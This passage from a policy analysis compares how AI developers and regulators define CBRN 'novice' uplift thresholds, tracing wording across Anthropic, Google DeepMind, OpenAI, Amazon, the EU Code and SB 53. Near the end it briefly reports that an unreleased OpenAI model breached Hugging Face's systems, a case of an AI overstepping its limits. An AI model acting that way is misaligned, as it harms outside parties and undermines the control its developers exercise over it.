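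Another footnote refers readers to "similar discussions" in Sandbrink (2023), Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), and a 2024 RAND report. All three come from researchers, and RAND had helped with the executive order. The order itself does not appear, but that proves little, because the Forum had no reason to cite a revoked order and some reason not to. The choice of works does suggest where the Forum's staff looked for the reasoning behind the threshold.

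An industry body also has an interest in finding consensus. The Forum published its brief between the third draft and the final version of the EU Code, and the brief reads like an answer to the question about consensus that the Code's chairs had asked readers of the first draft. If the Forum hoped the chairs would adopt the non-expert threshold, it failed, because the final Code refers to "malicious actors".

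### Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 but barely changed its description of the novice. The lower threshold in version 3.0 covers models that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons. These phrases come from the summary of the 2024 policy. Anthropic removed the 2024 appendix's assumptions that attackers have funding and up to a year of time, along with the comparison with the online resources of 2023.

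Anthropic made a much bigger change to what the threshold triggers. Under the 2024 policy, a model that crossed the threshold had to have the ASL-3 safeguards. In the 2026 version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow unilaterally. For the novice threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also expects to meet the stricter industry-wide recommendation, but does not guarantee it.

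A developer can leave a threshold's wording about science graduates unchanged for two years while changing what the company must do when a model meets it. Anyone who compared only the wording of the thresholds would miss that change.

Anthropic also chose not to use a legal definition of "catastrophic risk" in the policy that contains the novice tier. It wrote that it uses the term in its plain meaning rather than "adopting any specific statutory definition", and that separate documents deal with laws such as California's SB 53.

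Anthropic's own summaries of the lower threshold, which it now calls CB-1, sometimes omit the person being helped. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described CB-1 as capabilities "around the synthesis of non-novel weapons", without mentioning who gains them, and it used nearly the same phrase in the card for Claude Opus 5. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic referred to "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons, which could describe a novice or a skilled group without equipment. In September, Anthropic again referred to a novice, writing that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help "someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon".

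These are summaries, and the policy's wording governs, but they show which part of the threshold Anthropic's staff treat as essential when they have only one line to describe it. In two of the four cards, that part was the kind of weapon. The summaries also narrow the act from creating or obtaining and then deploying a weapon to synthesising one. The executive order used "synthesize" too, but here the word applies only to chemical and biological weapons, for which it is a natural choice, so it isn't evidence that the wording was borrowed from the order.

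### From novices to scarce experts

By September 2026 Anthropic treated several of its models as past the novice threshold, so the practical question was whether models had reached the next one. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the company's assessment of Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's tests now focus on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers. It urged the company to develop new evaluations for this with third parties, because the most recent automated one dated from May.

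In version 3.0, the upper threshold was about helping threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised it in May 2026, and a model now crosses it if it can substitute for the scarce expertise that is the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic defines "without the model" as having only the best AI models of 2023, so this threshold has a baseline tied to a specific year, which the lower threshold no longer has.

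In a sense the upper level is also a non-expert threshold, because whether somebody is a non-expert depends on the task. The recent PhDs would be experts under Google DeepMind's 2024 definition, "PhD or above", and under Microsoft's. At this level, though, they are treated like the science graduate, as a group that wants a weapon and lacks knowledge that the model supplies.

At this level Anthropic does cite a government. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* refers to the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment in support of the company's concern about sophisticated actors and state weapons programmes. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. So Anthropic will credit officials when it has relied on them for its description of an attacker, in this case a state with trained scientists.

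### Google DeepMind's second, lower level

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, has two CBRN levels. Both concern "low to medium resourced actors" and neither mentions the actors' skill. The older level applies if a model gives these actors enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". The new "tracked" level applies if the uplift creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm".

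The type of actor named in a threshold also affects security recommendations. Google reasons that these actors would gain the most from the model but are unlikely to be capable of stealing it, and bases its recommended level of protection on that. The same reasoning would apply to a threshold for novices only if they also had little money, since a wealthy novice could hire hackers.

Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so its baseline excludes rival chatbots. The company does consider rival models when it decides whether to release its own. If other public models are similarly capable and have weak safeguards, it considers the extra risk from its own release "likely low". A model can therefore reach the uplift threshold and still be released because such models are already public.

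California's SB 53 may have influenced Google's decision to add the lower level. The law took effect in January 2026, three months before version 3.1, and covers much smaller harms than most frameworks do. OpenAI's document for complying with the law covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its own framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A developer with thresholds only for the largest disasters would have had reason to add a lower one. Google's change log gives no reason for the new level, but its list of related work includes Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53. If the law did prompt the change, it affected how much harm counts but not how the framework describes the attacker.

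### Copying the EU Code and keeping the novice

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the California law and the EU Code. It uses government wording, which OpenAI had a legal reason to adopt.

| | EU Code, July 2025 | OpenAI's compliance document |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | "Attacks or accidents" | "Attacks or accidents" |
| Who gains | "Malicious actors" | "Malicious actors" |
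| How much help | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry" |
| Stages | "Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" | "Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" |

The wording matches the regulator's description of the risk closely enough to show that OpenAI copied it directly. Four pages later, OpenAI sets out its risk tiers for CBRN and uses its own description of the person a model might help. Tier 2 repeats its 2025 novice threshold word for word, including the "basic relevant technical background" and the tools available in 2021.

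The two do not match exactly. "Malicious actors" includes trained people, but Tier 1 covers "minor uplift" to experts, and Tier 3 covers experts with a highly dangerous novel threat. A model that gave experts a lot of help with a known weapon would fall between those tiers unless it also enabled novices. It probably would enable them, but the document does not establish this, and the EU's AI Office might reasonably ask about it.

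Novice tiers contain no matches comparable to those in the table. Companies copied official text closely in 2023, when Anthropic repeated the White House's phrases on security, and again in this document. If the executive order had been the source of the novice tier, some trace of its four verbs would probably appear in at least one developer's threshold, though a company that borrowed only the idea would leave no such trace.

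### "Expert-level assistance" in California

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses the phrase "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, which refers to the level of the help rather than the skill of the person receiving it. It can also miss a case that a novice threshold covers. A model that could coach a beginner only as well as a good laboratory technician might give the beginner enough help to succeed, yet fall short of "expert-level".

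Amazon had used a similar phrase months before California enacted the law. Its threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduced it, covers "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would enable a non-subject matter expert to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Amazon specifies both the expert-level help and the non-expert who receives it, while California's clause specifies only the help. Legislators could have shortened Amazon's wording, but "expert-level" is such a common description of AI systems that the similarity is weak evidence that they did. Like Amazon, OpenAI mentions both the help and the non-expert in its examples for Tier 2, where the model gives help "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that a non-specialist would struggle to find.

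The link between company frameworks and the California law is clearer in their structure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is persuasive for SB 53, which requires companies to publish the kind of document that several were already publishing. It is less persuasive for the AI Act, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the first framework existed. The claim would fit the EU Code better.

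So California adopted the companies' instrument without their novice, and companies remain free to rewrite that part of their frameworks.

### Washington turns to cyber risk

Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, focuses on cyber risk, so it is unlikely to be the source of any developer's weapons threshold. Every novice tier described here also predates it.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and another, Astra, appeared to be reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical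 capabilities* (2026). It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework.

In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 framework, including its novice tier. The stated reasons for rewriting the framework concern hacking and control of the company's own models, so if the description of the novice also changes, it will be hard to attribute that to the order's revocation nineteen months earlier.
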